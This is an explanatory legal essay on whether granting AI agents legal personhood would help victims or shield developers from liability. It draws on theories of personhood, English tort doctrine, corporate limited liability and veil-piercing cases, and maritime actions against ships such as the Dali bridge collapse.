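# Legal personhood for AI agents and the risk that it shields developers from liability

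## What it means to be a legal person

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. In modern legal systems, human beings have this status from birth. Companies also have it, so they can own factories, sign leases and appear in court, although they have no body or mind. Legislatures and courts have also given the status, or parts of it, to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Legal scholars have debated personhood for artificial intelligence since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article that many still consider the classic on the subject. Politicians have now joined the debate, including Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, as Brakel recounts in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026).

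The practical interest in AI personhood comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, contract or publish without a human approving each step. Some supporters argue that making an agent a separate legal person would give anyone it harms somebody to sue. Opponents fear that it would let the company behind the agent avoid liability, leaving the victim to sue an agent that has no money. Either could happen, depending on which rights and duties come with the new status, since calling an agent a "person" doesn't settle what they are.

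### A bundle of rights and duties

Most lawyers define a legal person as anything that holds legal rights or duties, and class everything else as a thing. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls this the Orthodox View and argues that it gives wrong answers. Animal welfare statutes give cows protections that look much like rights, yet lawyers do not class cows as legal persons. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were property, but prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. In 2014 a New York court applied a stricter test, refusing to recognise chimpanzees as legal persons because a legal person must have both rights and duties. Taken literally, that test would also exclude human infants.

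Kurki proposes instead the Bundle Theory, in which personhood consists of many separate legal positions, which Kurki calls incidents, and a legal person is an entity that holds a large number of them. Two imaginary people illustrate the difference between passive and active incidents. Mari, an infant, can own a house, others can make contracts in her name, and nobody can own her. If someone injures her, a representative can sue and collect compensation on her behalf. These incidents are passive because Mari need not do anything to have them. Solveig, an adult, has all of the same incidents, plus two active ones. She can exercise her rights herself, by signing a contract or deciding to sue, and she is legally responsible if she injures someone or commits a crime.

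A legal system can grant the rights and duties in this bundle separately, and some have done so unjustly. American slaves bore criminal responsibility but lacked nearly everything else in the bundle. Under the old English doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal position merged in many respects with her husband's. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, also describes legal personhood as a bundle. The usual contents it lists are owning property, holding rights and owing obligations, making contracts, and suing and being sued, and it adds that different kinds of person can have different bundles. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) counts this flexibility as an advantage, since lawmakers could choose an AI system's rights and duties to suit their policy aims.

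The parts of legal personhood can be separated, but some depend on others. The clearest example in Kurki's earlier chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) is compensation, since a court can order an AI system to pay damages only if the system can own property. Punishment requires less, because a court could have an AI system switched off even if it owned nothing. The threat might deter even a system with no instinct for self-preservation if the system pursues goals, because it could not reach them once disabled.

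Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes AI personhood, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" legal personhood. Thin personhood, which companies and rivers have, covers property, contracts and lawsuits. The thick kind, which human citizens have, adds political rights such as voting and free speech. The distinction is useful but imprecise, since corporations in the United States already have some constitutional rights, as Kurki points out.

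Kurki concedes that the Bundle Theory, unlike the Orthodox View, draws no sharp line between an entity with a few rights and a legal person. This drawback seems minor for questions about liability. A victim needs to know whether the entity can be sued and whether it has money, and neither can be determined just from whether it is a legal person.

### Consciousness, standing and moral status

None of the incidents of legal personhood that matter for commerce requires consciousness. Companies already hold them without being conscious, and Kurki extends the point to machines. For an AI system to make contracts, its business partners must be able to rely on it to adjust its behaviour to what it has signed. Whether it experiences agreeing is irrelevant to a legal contract, though perhaps not to a moral promise. Baeyaert (2025) similarly argues in *Beyond Personhood* that lawmakers extended personhood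 to entities from Roman municipalities to modern companies and rivers because it helped them to govern, without first looking for a mind or a conscience.

Scholars disagree about whether there is any limit on what can be a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that an AI system becomes a legal person as soon as a legislature, court or head of state decides that it is one. Kurki replies that a law conferring personhood on a particular sip of coffee would be hard even to understand, and that a legal person must at least have interests or be able to act. But Kurki's limit leaves room for AI systems, so the dispute matters little here. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality but none has to, a position both camps could probably accept. Chesterman advises all of them to refrain for now.

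Standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, is narrower than personhood. In Kurki's scheme it is one incident of personhood among many. A company with a full set of commercial rights still has no standing to sue over a contract between two strangers. Conversely, a statute could allow someone to bring one type of claim in the name of a forest without letting the forest own land or owe money.

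Legal personhood also differs from moral status, which concerns whether a being counts morally in its own right, so that harming it wrongs the being itself and not merely its owner. Many people would say that a dog has moral status even though it is not a legal person, and hardly anyone thinks it cruel to dissolve a shell company, which is one. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots thought to feel pain. Such robots might hold a legal right but would remain property, much as protected animals do. Chesterman similarly distinguishes inherent reasons for granting personhood, which appeal to what the entity deserves, from instrumental reasons, which appeal to what the grant would do for everyone else. The argument that AI personhood would help victims recover their losses is instrumental, so it depends on whether victims would in fact recover more.

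### Four ways to owe money for harm

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI purchasing agent to buy timber. The agent orders 90,000 oak boards from a small sawmill instead of the 900 the workshop needs. The sawmill borrows heavily to fill the order. The furniture maker cannot use or pay for that many boards, and the sawmill faces bankruptcy. The furniture maker is usually called the deployer, the business that puts the AI system to use. The company that built and controls the underlying model is called the developer.

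The sawmill would look first to the contract. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer, so the order would ordinarily count as the furniture maker's own. But a contract is worth little if the buyer cannot pay, and the sawmill has no contract with the developer. It then needs a liability that the law imposes without any agreement. There are four kinds, described here as they apply in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement of that law in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues.

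**Negligence** is liability for carelessness. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard the duty required, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The sawmill might argue that a reasonable business would never let software spend without a cap, and that a cap would have stopped the order. To claim against the developer, the sawmill would have to show that the developer owed it a duty despite never having heard of it. A negligence claim here would also be difficult because English courts allow claims for purely financial loss only in limited circumstances. And there may have been no carelessness, since the Law Commission describes cases in which an AI system caused harm even though everyone who dealt with it seems to have acted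 reasonably. In such cases, the victim cannot recover the loss in negligence.

**Strict liability** removes the need to prove carelessness. If a statute made deployers strictly liable for their purchasing agents, the sawmill would only have to show that the agent's order caused its loss, and the furniture maker's sensible caps and careful tests would be no defence. English law has no such statute, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that liability without fault is the exception there.

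**Product liability** is the liability of those who make or supply a defective product, and in England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes it strict. For the Act to apply, the product must generally be a physical thing, and it must cause death, personal injury or damage to private property. The Act would not cover the sawmill's loss, because the purchasing agent was supplied as software and the loss was financial. If the same AI system had been built into a forklift that crushed a worker's foot, the worker could have relied on the Act.

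**Vicarious liability** makes one person liable for a wrong that another commits. Typically, an employer pays for an employee's negligence on the job. If a clerk at the furniture maker had carelessly switched off the spending cap, the furniture maker could be vicariously liable. If no clerk was involved and the agent erred, the furniture maker would not be vicariously liable, because an AI system cannot owe duties under English law and so cannot commit a legal wrong for which someone else could answer. SCL reports the taskforce's conclusion that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's acts as such.

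If a legislature gave the purchasing agent duties of its own, the agent could commit a wrong, and under this last rule a court could in principle hold the furniture maker vicariously liable for it, as it would for a wrong by the clerk. Personhood therefore does not necessarily shield the humans from liability. A statute that created the new person would have to say whether the businesses behind it remain liable for its conduct.

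### Four questions for every legal person

AI systems are not currently legal persons. The Law Commission states this for England and Wales, and Baeyaert finds the same in the European Union, the United States and China, which all regulate the people and companies behind AI systems. Two supposed exceptions are weak. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, which Kurki regards as a marketing stunt because it had no known legal effect. A Virginia statute gives sidewalk delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki reads this as a drafter's shortcut for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and notes that the same code refers to the rights of a bicycle. A driver who damaged a delivery robot would presumably compensate its owner.

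Current legal doctrine traces an agent's harm back to a principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts, which leaves a gap when an agent has no accountable principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses agents that were deliberately set up without one or have outlived or lost their owners, and leaves open whether the law should recognise them as persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats ownerless agents as a main reason to consider some form of personhood, and compares them to a ship that can be held liable for damage.

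Four questions clarify what an entity's legal status means for the people it might harm, whether the entity is a company, a ship, a river or an AI system.

1. *What can it do in law?* It may be able to own, contract, sue and answer a lawsuit, or to do only one or two of these.
2. *Which humans act for it?* Mari has a guardian and a company has directors. If nobody acts for an entity, a court may have no one to whom it can address an order.
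3. *Which assets pay its debts?* If Mary sets up a company called Mary Inc., the company's creditors normally cannot take Mary's house, because of the rule of limited liability. Mary's own creditors can usually reach the value of Mary Inc., because she owns it.
4. *Who else stays liable?* The law may still make owners, managers or manufacturers pay, or it may release them.

Three of these questions correspond to scales that Kurki proposes for AI systems. The first measures how independently the system can exercise legal powers. At the middle setting, for example, someone else can cancel its contracts afterwards. The second measures how separate its assets and debts are from its owner's, and the third measures how much of the responsibility for harm rests on the system. Today the purchasing agent ranks lowest on all three, because it has no assets and its orders and errors count as those of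 the business that uses it.

A legislature could move the agent up one scale without moving it on another, with very different results for the sawmill depending on how it did so. If the law gave the agent its own fund for paying claims and kept the furniture maker fully liable, the sawmill would have two sources of payment instead of one. If the law made the agent solely responsible, released the furniture maker and the developer, and required no fund, the sawmill could win its case and collect nothing. Chesterman describes the same outcome for a self-driving car with legal personality, whose manufacturer could argue that the car should pay. Victims fare better in Kurki's example of a fully independent AI system. It trades shares, breaks insider dealing rules, and pays the fines and compensation from its own property, while its designers owe nothing. This works only if the system has enough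 property to cover the harm, which legal personhood does not guarantee.

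## How corporations separate owners from debts

Companies are the most common legal persons that pay for harm out of their own property rather than their owners'. They do this through asset partitioning, which divides property into separate pools that are available for different debts. Limited liability, which protected Mary's house from the creditors of Mary Inc., is only one side of asset partitioning, as Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) point out. The other side, called entity shielding, protects the company's property from the owners' personal creditors. If a shareholder in a bakery goes bankrupt, the shareholder's creditors can take the shares, but they cannot seize the ovens ahead of the bakery's own suppliers.

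### Aron Salomon's boot company

Owners limit their liability by registering a company as a new legal person and moving assets into it. The company's creditors can claim only those assets, not the owners' other wealth. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld this arrangement in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897).

Aron Salomon had made boots in east London for more than thirty years when he registered a company in July 1892. The Companies Act 1862 required at least seven people to sign the founding document and take one share each, so Salomon signed with his wife, a daughter and four sons. He then sold his business to the company for more than £39,000, far more than it was worth. Most of the money went back into the company or paid off the business's old debts. Salomon kept about £1,000 in cash, 20,001 of the company's 20,007 shares and £10,000 of debentures, which are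 certificates of a loan to a company. The debentures were secured on the company's assets.

Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon hit the company. Salomon used the debentures to raise £5,000 from an outside lender and passed the money on to the company, but the company failed anyway. The lender had the first claim on whatever remained. Salomon claimed the roughly £1,055 that would be left after that under the debentures. The unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733, would get nothing.

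The company's liquidator asked the courts to make Salomon pay those creditors personally. The trial judge agreed, treating the company as Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal reached the same result because it thought Parliament had never meant to let one man trade this way. The House of Lords unanimously reversed both decisions. The Act required seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent of one another or to hold substantial stakes. Lord Macnaghten wrote that the company was in law "a different person altogether" from the people who had founded it, even if the same people ran the business and took the profits.

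The judges had some sympathy for the unpaid creditors. Macnaghten called it "a great scandal" that debenture holders could usually take everything when a company failed. But the creditors had known that they were dealing with a limited company, and they could have looked up who held its shares and debentures. In Lord Herschell's words, "no one need trust a limited liability company unless he so please". That is a reasonable answer to a leather merchant who sold to Salomon on credit, but not to a pedestrian run over by the company's delivery cart, who would never have chosen to deal with the company.

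### Why the law protects owners

Before limited liability, anyone who successfully sued a business could seek payment from its owners' personal assets. *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) explains that entrepreneurs therefore invested mainly in businesses they could control closely. Most companies had only a few owners, which made it hard to raise money for large projects during the Industrial Revolution.

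*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) sets out the economic argument in more detail. A cautious investor might refuse to back a promising venture if they had even a small chance of losing their house. Limited liability moves part of that risk to creditors, who may be better at judging or bearing it. It also makes shares easier to trade. If shareholders had to cover a company's debts, the risk of owning a share would depend partly on how rich the other shareholders were. Investors would have to research one another, and would probably make a few large investments instead of many small ones.

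These benefits are substantial but greatest for companies with many shareholders. A company with a single owner does not need a market in its shares. The case for limited liability is weaker still when the owner is another company, whose own shareholders already have limited liability.

Scherer extends the argument to AI. Under strict product liability, companies might restrict how much their AI systems can learn after sale, because they could not predict what the systems would do. Scherer suggests that it may eventually make sense to recognise AI systems as legally separate and limit the liability of their designers, makers and owners, much as the law does for shareholders. In this version, AI personhood would mainly serve to protect developers from liability.

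### Lenders can bargain and accident victims cannot

A bank that lends to a small company knows it may not be able to reach the owner's wealth. It can charge more interest, take a mortgage over the company's premises, or ask for a personal guarantee, which lets it collect from the owner despite limited liability. Trade suppliers have less bargaining power, but they can protect themselves to some extent. The sawmill in the earlier example could have asked for a deposit before it cut 90,000 boards.

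The victim of an accident has no chance to do any of this. Thompson sees small, uninformed creditors as being in much the same position, because they too bear a risk they did not knowingly accept or charge for.

Accident victims are also poorly protected when a company fails, a problem Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman examined in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages. Under American bankruptcy rules, tort victims are paid after secured lenders and share whatever is left with the ordinary creditors. If a company owns $1 million of equipment and has borrowed $900,000 against it, only $100,000 remains for everyone else. The owner can be a secured lender, as Salomon was.

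An owner may also close the company before anyone discovers the harm. State laws commonly keep shareholders liable for three to five years after a company dissolves, up to the value of what they received from it. An illness caused by a toxic product can take longer than that to appear.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability distorts business decisions. An owner who can lose no more than the company's assets will spend too little on preventing accidents that would cost more than those assets are worth. Dangerous businesses will also attract too much investment, because they can be profitable for their owners even when they do more harm than good.

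### Ten taxi companies

The best-known American example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. William Carlton controlled ten companies, each with two taxis as its only assets, according to the legal study guide Quimbee. Casebriefs, another study guide, describes this arrangement as common in the taxi trade. Each taxi carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum state law required. John Walkovszky alleged that a cab owned by one of the companies, Seon Cab Corporation, had hit and injured him. He sued Carlton and all ten companies, alleging that the companies were a single business with shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

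To see why it mattered, suppose that a court awarded an injured pedestrian $100,000 and that each cab would sell for $5,000. A company with two cabs could pay only $20,000, with $10,000 from the insurance and $10,000 from selling the cabs, while a company with all twenty cabs could pay the full award. Each cab added to a company gives people injured by its other cabs more to collect, so the owner has a reason to keep each company small.

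The court dismissed the claim against Carlton personally, though it allowed Walkovszky to try again. Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that it was lawful to form several companies and to buy only the minimum insurance, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. He wrote that running the ten companies as one business might make the other nine liable, but Carlton would be liable only if he had in effect been running the taxis as his personal business. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that Carlton had deliberately left the companies without enough money to pay for accidents that were bound to happen.

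Walkovszky then rewrote the complaint, and in 1968 the New York Court of Appeals allowed the claim against Carlton to proceed. The separation between Carlton and the companies was therefore not absolute, but after two years of appeals Walkovszky still had to prove the allegations at trial.

### When courts make owners pay

Walkovszky was asking the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means making shareholders pay a company's debts despite limited liability. Almost no American state statutes cover the subject, so it is left to judges. The grounds Thompson lists include starting a company with too little money, mixing its funds with the owner's, neglecting formalities such as meetings and records, and misleading creditors about who will pay. In 1926 the judge Benjamin Cardozo complained that this area of law was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". Judges still often add that the company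 was the owner's "alter ego", which does little to explain the decision.

Thompson collected the veil-piercing decisions in a large legal database up to 1985. Courts pierced the veil in 636 of the 1,583 cases (40%). The rate barely changed from the 1960s (41%) to the 1980s (39%). Courts pierced the veil more often when a company had fewer shareholders, and never in the nine cases about publicly traded companies.

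Two of Thompson's results contradicted what many scholars had expected. Courts pierced the veil less often in tort cases than in contract cases, although contract creditors are better able to protect themselves. They also pierced it less often when the shareholder was another company rather than an individual. If a developer put its AI agents into a subsidiary, someone injured by an agent would face both disadvantages.

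Thompson's 40% figure covers only reported decisions, so it is not a victim's chance of holding the owner liable. Most disputes settle, and many people with a weak claim, or too little money to fight a long case, never sue. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) later reviewed 30 years of cases. Piercing rates had fallen since Thompson's study, but the paper found no significant downward trend when it combined its data with those of other studies.

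Critics have called courts' decisions to pierce the corporate veil irrational, and some want the practice abolished. *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) tested whether courts pierce in the right cases, using more than 300 recent decisions in which the creditor had won. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company.

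This is a fairly good defence of the decisions that courts do make, but it leaves out the cases that creditors lost. The two grounds also have limited use after an accident. Deception is rarely relevant, because a pedestrian hit by a taxi has not relied on the taxi company's accounts. The ground of taking money out of the company may not apply either, because an owner who never put much in has no need to withdraw it.

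### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

Akey and Appel (2020) used a Supreme Court decision about toxic waste to test the argument that limited liability makes owners careless. Their paper, *The Limits of Limited Liability*, appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021.

A 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of about $43 million for each site on the government's priority list. Courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that could not. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so, while those in other regions required the government to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable only if a court pierces the veil or if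 the parent itself operated the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough to make the parent liable.

The decision gave parents new protection in the regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel could therefore compare two groups of plants, with about half of their sample in each. They used a method known as difference-in-differences:

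*effect = (change at newly protected plants) − (change at the other plants)*

Subtracting the second change removes any trend that affected both groups, such as a general decline in pollution. The data covered 1994 to 2003 and 6,953 parent companies, which averaged 2.8 plants each. The comparison also accounted for differences between parents and between chemicals from one year to the next.

In the five years after *Bestfoods*, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others, and by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, but they did not seem to be producing more. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, whose parents were the most likely to have had to pay under the old rules. The subsidiaries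 also became financially weaker, and the share rated as high-risk rose by about one percentage point from an average of 4.3%.

The main worry with this kind of study is that something else happening in the same regions at the same time caused the increase. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision. The result also held when they left out any one region and when they compared only neighbouring states. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect, because plants estimate their own emissions and nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution.

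The study is good evidence that companies take fewer precautions when the law protects them from a subsidiary's debts. It suggests that the effect is strongest where the subsidiary could not have paid for the harm. The increase was moderate, at 5% to 9%. Other environmental rules still applied to these plants, and the subsidiaries themselves remained liable.

### Proposals to end limited liability for torts

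Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 to keep limited liability for contracts and abolish it for torts. If a company could not pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Someone who owned 1% of a company that was $50 million short would owe $500,000. Nobody would have to cover another shareholder's part, so the proposal avoids one of the main arguments for limited liability, which is that without it investors would have to worry about one another's wealth.

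Some small businesses would close under this rule because they could not afford enough insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as an advantage, since such businesses survive only because their victims in effect subsidise them. They also cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that found small firms multiplied unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. Firms seemed to be splitting up to avoid liability, although the study did not show how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones.

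Collecting from owners would be difficult. They could sell risky companies to people with few assets, or go bankrupt themselves. A large company has many thousands of shareholders, often in different states and countries, and LoPucki argues in *Against Limited Liability* that victims might need thousands of lawsuits to reach them. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares. This approach is attractive for AI systems because a developer might control one that had its own legal status without owning it in any ordinary sense.

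LoPucki also cites an estimate that limited liability costs the American economy 20% of GDP by letting businesses shift risks onto others. This seems very high. Schley, who defends limited liability, calls it a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. That's a fair question, since an underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that only about 100 claims a year used up the full coverage on its 350,000 business policies.

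But such figures can miss undercompensated victims. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance that causes $150 million of harm. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning in court but could collect at most $60 million, so going to trial is worth $40 million on average, and a $45 million offer from the insurer is worth accepting. If the shareholders were liable and could pay, the claim would be worth $100 million. The victim therefore gives up more than half of the claim's value in a settlement that looks like an ordinary insurance payment within the policy limit.

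Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, proposes a more modest reform. Owners would lose their protection if their company did something likely to injure people and they had not provided a reasonable amount of insurance or cash to cover the injuries. Carlton's liability would have depended on whether $10,000 was a reasonable amount for a New York taxi. This rule seems easier to apply than collecting from every shareholder, but judges would have to decide what is reasonable for each kind of business. For a new technology, they would have few past accidents to go on.

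No American state has adopted Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. One explanation, from Verstein, is that states compete for the fees companies pay to incorporate. A state that expands limited liability attracts more companies, while many of the people those companies harm live elsewhere. A state that charged fees to register AI systems as legal persons, or to register companies run by AI agents, would have the same incentive.

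## How a ship can be sued in its own name

Incorporation mostly protects owners from the people their business harms. Maritime law has an older arrangement that helps those people by letting them sue a ship as well as, or instead of, its owner. Lawyers call a lawsuit against a ship an action *in rem*, Latin for "against a thing". An ordinary lawsuit, against a human being or a company, is an action *in personam*.

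### How arrest works

Suppose a visiting freighter runs into a fishing boat and does $300,000 of damage. The freighter belongs to a company registered overseas, with no office or bank account in the country. The fisherman files a claim that names the freighter as the defendant, and a court officer arrests it, which bars it from leaving port. An idle ship earns nothing and still costs money to keep, so its owner usually posts security, such as a bank guarantee for $300,000, to get it released. The guarantee then replaces the ship as the source of payment. If nobody comes forward, the court can decide the case with the ship as the only defendant, sell it and pay the fisherman from the proceeds.

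A claimant can sue a ship without finding its owner, or even knowing who the owner is. In *The Meteor* (1866), a case in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York, the government wanted to confiscate a vessel that it said someone had fitted out to attack a country at peace with the United States. The court saw no need to decide who really owned the vessel, because only the vessel was being sued.

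Keeping the ship in port matters just as much. On 13 November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a river cruise ship docked in New Orleans with about 240 people aboard. The tanker's lawyers blamed a sudden steering failure and asked for the ship's release, but a federal judge refused, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*. Claimants had already filed 13 lawsuits and would have had far less to pursue locally if the tanker had sailed.

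A collision also gives the victim a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that arises at the moment of impact. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this lien follows the ship to any new owner, although a victim who waits too long can lose it. Maritime law traditionally put such claims ahead of other creditors' claims, whereas accident victims of an ordinary American company are paid after its secured lenders.

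Many shipping groups put each vessel in a separate company, much as William Carlton did with his taxis. Arresting a ship secures only that ship for victims, not the rest of the fleet, but one ship is normally worth far more than the two cabs each of Carlton's companies owned.

### Liable ships with innocent owners

American courts have held ships liable even when their owners had done nothing wrong, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). The armed merchant brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage. Over the next few weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, stopped other ships and fired at them for no clear reason. His crew eventually told the American consul in Brazil, and the U.S. Navy seized the brig.

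The government admitted that the owners had neither authorised nor contemplated any of this, but they still lost the brig under an 1819 piracy law. The court wrote that the vessel was "treated as the offender" because this was "the only adequate means" of suppressing such wrongs or compensating the injured. It quoted an earlier chief justice, John Marshall, who accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that a ship acts through its crew.

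The case is only indirect evidence that suing ships helps victims, because the 1819 law divided the proceeds of the sale between the government and the captors, and the victims of Nunez's attacks got nothing. Because the owners were innocent, they recovered their cargo, but they still lost the brig.

The case of *The China* is closer to a modern accident claim. In July 1863 the British steamship *China* sank the brig *Kentucky* just outside New York harbour. A local pilot, whom New York law required the steamship's captain to take aboard, was entirely at fault. English courts would have released both the ship and its owners because the owners had not chosen the pilot.

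The U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable. It wrote that a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because a pilot could seldom pay a large award and the victims with the greatest losses would be the least likely to recover them. American courts later held that owners were not personally liable in an ordinary lawsuit for such a pilot's negligence, so suing the ship could be a victim's only realistic way to collect.

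### Two theories of the action in rem

Lawyers have explained these results in two ways. Under the personification theory, the ship is itself the wrongdoer and owes the debt whether or not anyone else does. Under the procedural theory, arresting the ship is only a way to make the owner come to court and pay what the owner already owes.

The House of Lords had to choose between them in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in October 1997. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, the ship was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when fire broke out in a hold. In India, the cargo's owners sued the shipping company over the part of the cargo that never arrived. They then brought an action in rem in England over damage to the whole cargo. An English statute bars a claimant who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party again over the same matter,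 so the second case could go ahead only if the ship and its owner were different parties.

The Lords held that the owner had been the real defendant all along, which ended the English case. English law had been moving in this direction for about a century, judging by the earlier decisions listed in the case summary on CaseMine, a legal database. Under *The Dictator* (1892), an owner who came to court to defend a ship became a defendant personally. *The Tervaete* (1922) treated the action in rem as a way to make owners meet a personal liability.

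The procedural theory does not explain maritime liens very well. Someone who buys a ship without knowing about an earlier collision can lose it to the victim, even though the buyer owes the victim nothing personally. The theory has difficulty explaining the result in *The China* for a similar reason. In most collisions, though, the owner is liable anyway, and the victim recovers the same amount from the ship under either theory.

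### When the ship's value becomes a limit

The idea that a ship is liable for its own voyages can also work against victims. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a shipowner in the Middle Ages was liable only because he owned the ship, so his liability ended if the ship was lost or if he abandoned it to the creditors.

The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 preserves a version of this rule. If a ship was at fault without its owner's "privity or knowledge", roughly meaning that the owner neither took part in the fault nor knew about it, the owner owes at most the value of the ship and the freight charges for the voyage. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Norwich Company v. Wright* that the Act covers collisions.

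American courts value the ship after the accident, so if a $20 million freighter causes $15 million of harm and sinks, its owner may owe almost nothing. Most other maritime countries now base the limit on an owner's liability on the ship's size, so a wreck does not reduce it.

Congress passed the 1851 Act to encourage investment in shipping, much as defenders of limited liability want to encourage investment in companies. Most shipowners today are companies whose shareholders already have limited liability, so the Act protects those shareholders a second time.

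### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within a week, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability under the 1851 Act. They proposed a limit of about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Rebuilding the bridge could cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Settlement reached in shipping crash that destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge*. Even if other claimants had received nothing, the proposed limit would have covered only about 1% of that cost.

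The companies have agreed to pay far more than this. They settled with the US government for $102 million in cleanup costs (Simpson, 2026, *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*) and with Maryland's insurer for $350 million. In May 2026 they finalised a $2.25 billion settlement with Maryland, more than fifty times the limit they had proposed. The families of the dead workers settled for undisclosed amounts just before a trial, due to begin on 1 June, that would have decided whether the limit applied. The judge then postponed the trial indefinitely (AP, 2026). As of late 2026 he had apparently not ruled on the limit.

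The companies would not have paid $2.25 billion to settle if they had been confident of owing at most $43.7 million. They also had a discouraging precedent in Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Transocean tried to limit its liability to about $27 million under the same Act, lost in court and settled for $1.4 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims' Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

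The limit may still have given the *Dali* companies some bargaining power. Maryland accepted roughly half the cost of a new bridge, though it also considered what the companies and their insurers could pay. Both disasters were also very large, and the claimants were determined and well funded. Someone with a $200,000 claim might well accept a low offer rather than spend years arguing about what a shipowner knew.

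Other victims lost for a reason unrelated to the limit. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for purely financial losses, including those of longshoremen. He relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally allows such claims only from people whose own property the accident damaged. He allowed claims over a city water main, the county's shoreline and some cargo to proceed. A similar rule was an obstacle for the sawmill with 90,000 unwanted boards, and it would still be one if the purchasing agent were a legal person.

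Federal investigators traced the blackout to a loose wire and found the ship's manufacturer, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, partly at fault. Maryland intends to pursue Hyundai. Grace Ocean and Synergy have sued it, alleging that the ship was "fatally flawed". A judge dismissed their case and they have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. If the *Dali* were an AI agent, its owner and manager would be the deployer and Hyundai the developer. Arresting a ship puts pressure on the people who use it, but the builder has already been paid and loses nothing if a court sells the ship.

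### Could a claimant arrest an AI agent?

A ship is a useful extra defendant because it is valuable, people can tell it apart from other ships, and a court can physically hold it. An AI agent that exists only as software largely lacks all three properties.

If the sawmill could seize the furniture maker's purchasing agent, it would get a general model, which the developer rents out to many customers, and the furniture maker's own instructions, records and passwords. The instructions are worth little to anyone else. The model might be worth billions, but it belongs to the developer, and selling it to pay one sawmill could disrupt thousands of unrelated businesses. If a legislature gave the agent duties but no property, the agent would be more like the *China*'s pilot than the ship, because it could be at fault but would own nothing that could be sold to pay the sawmill.

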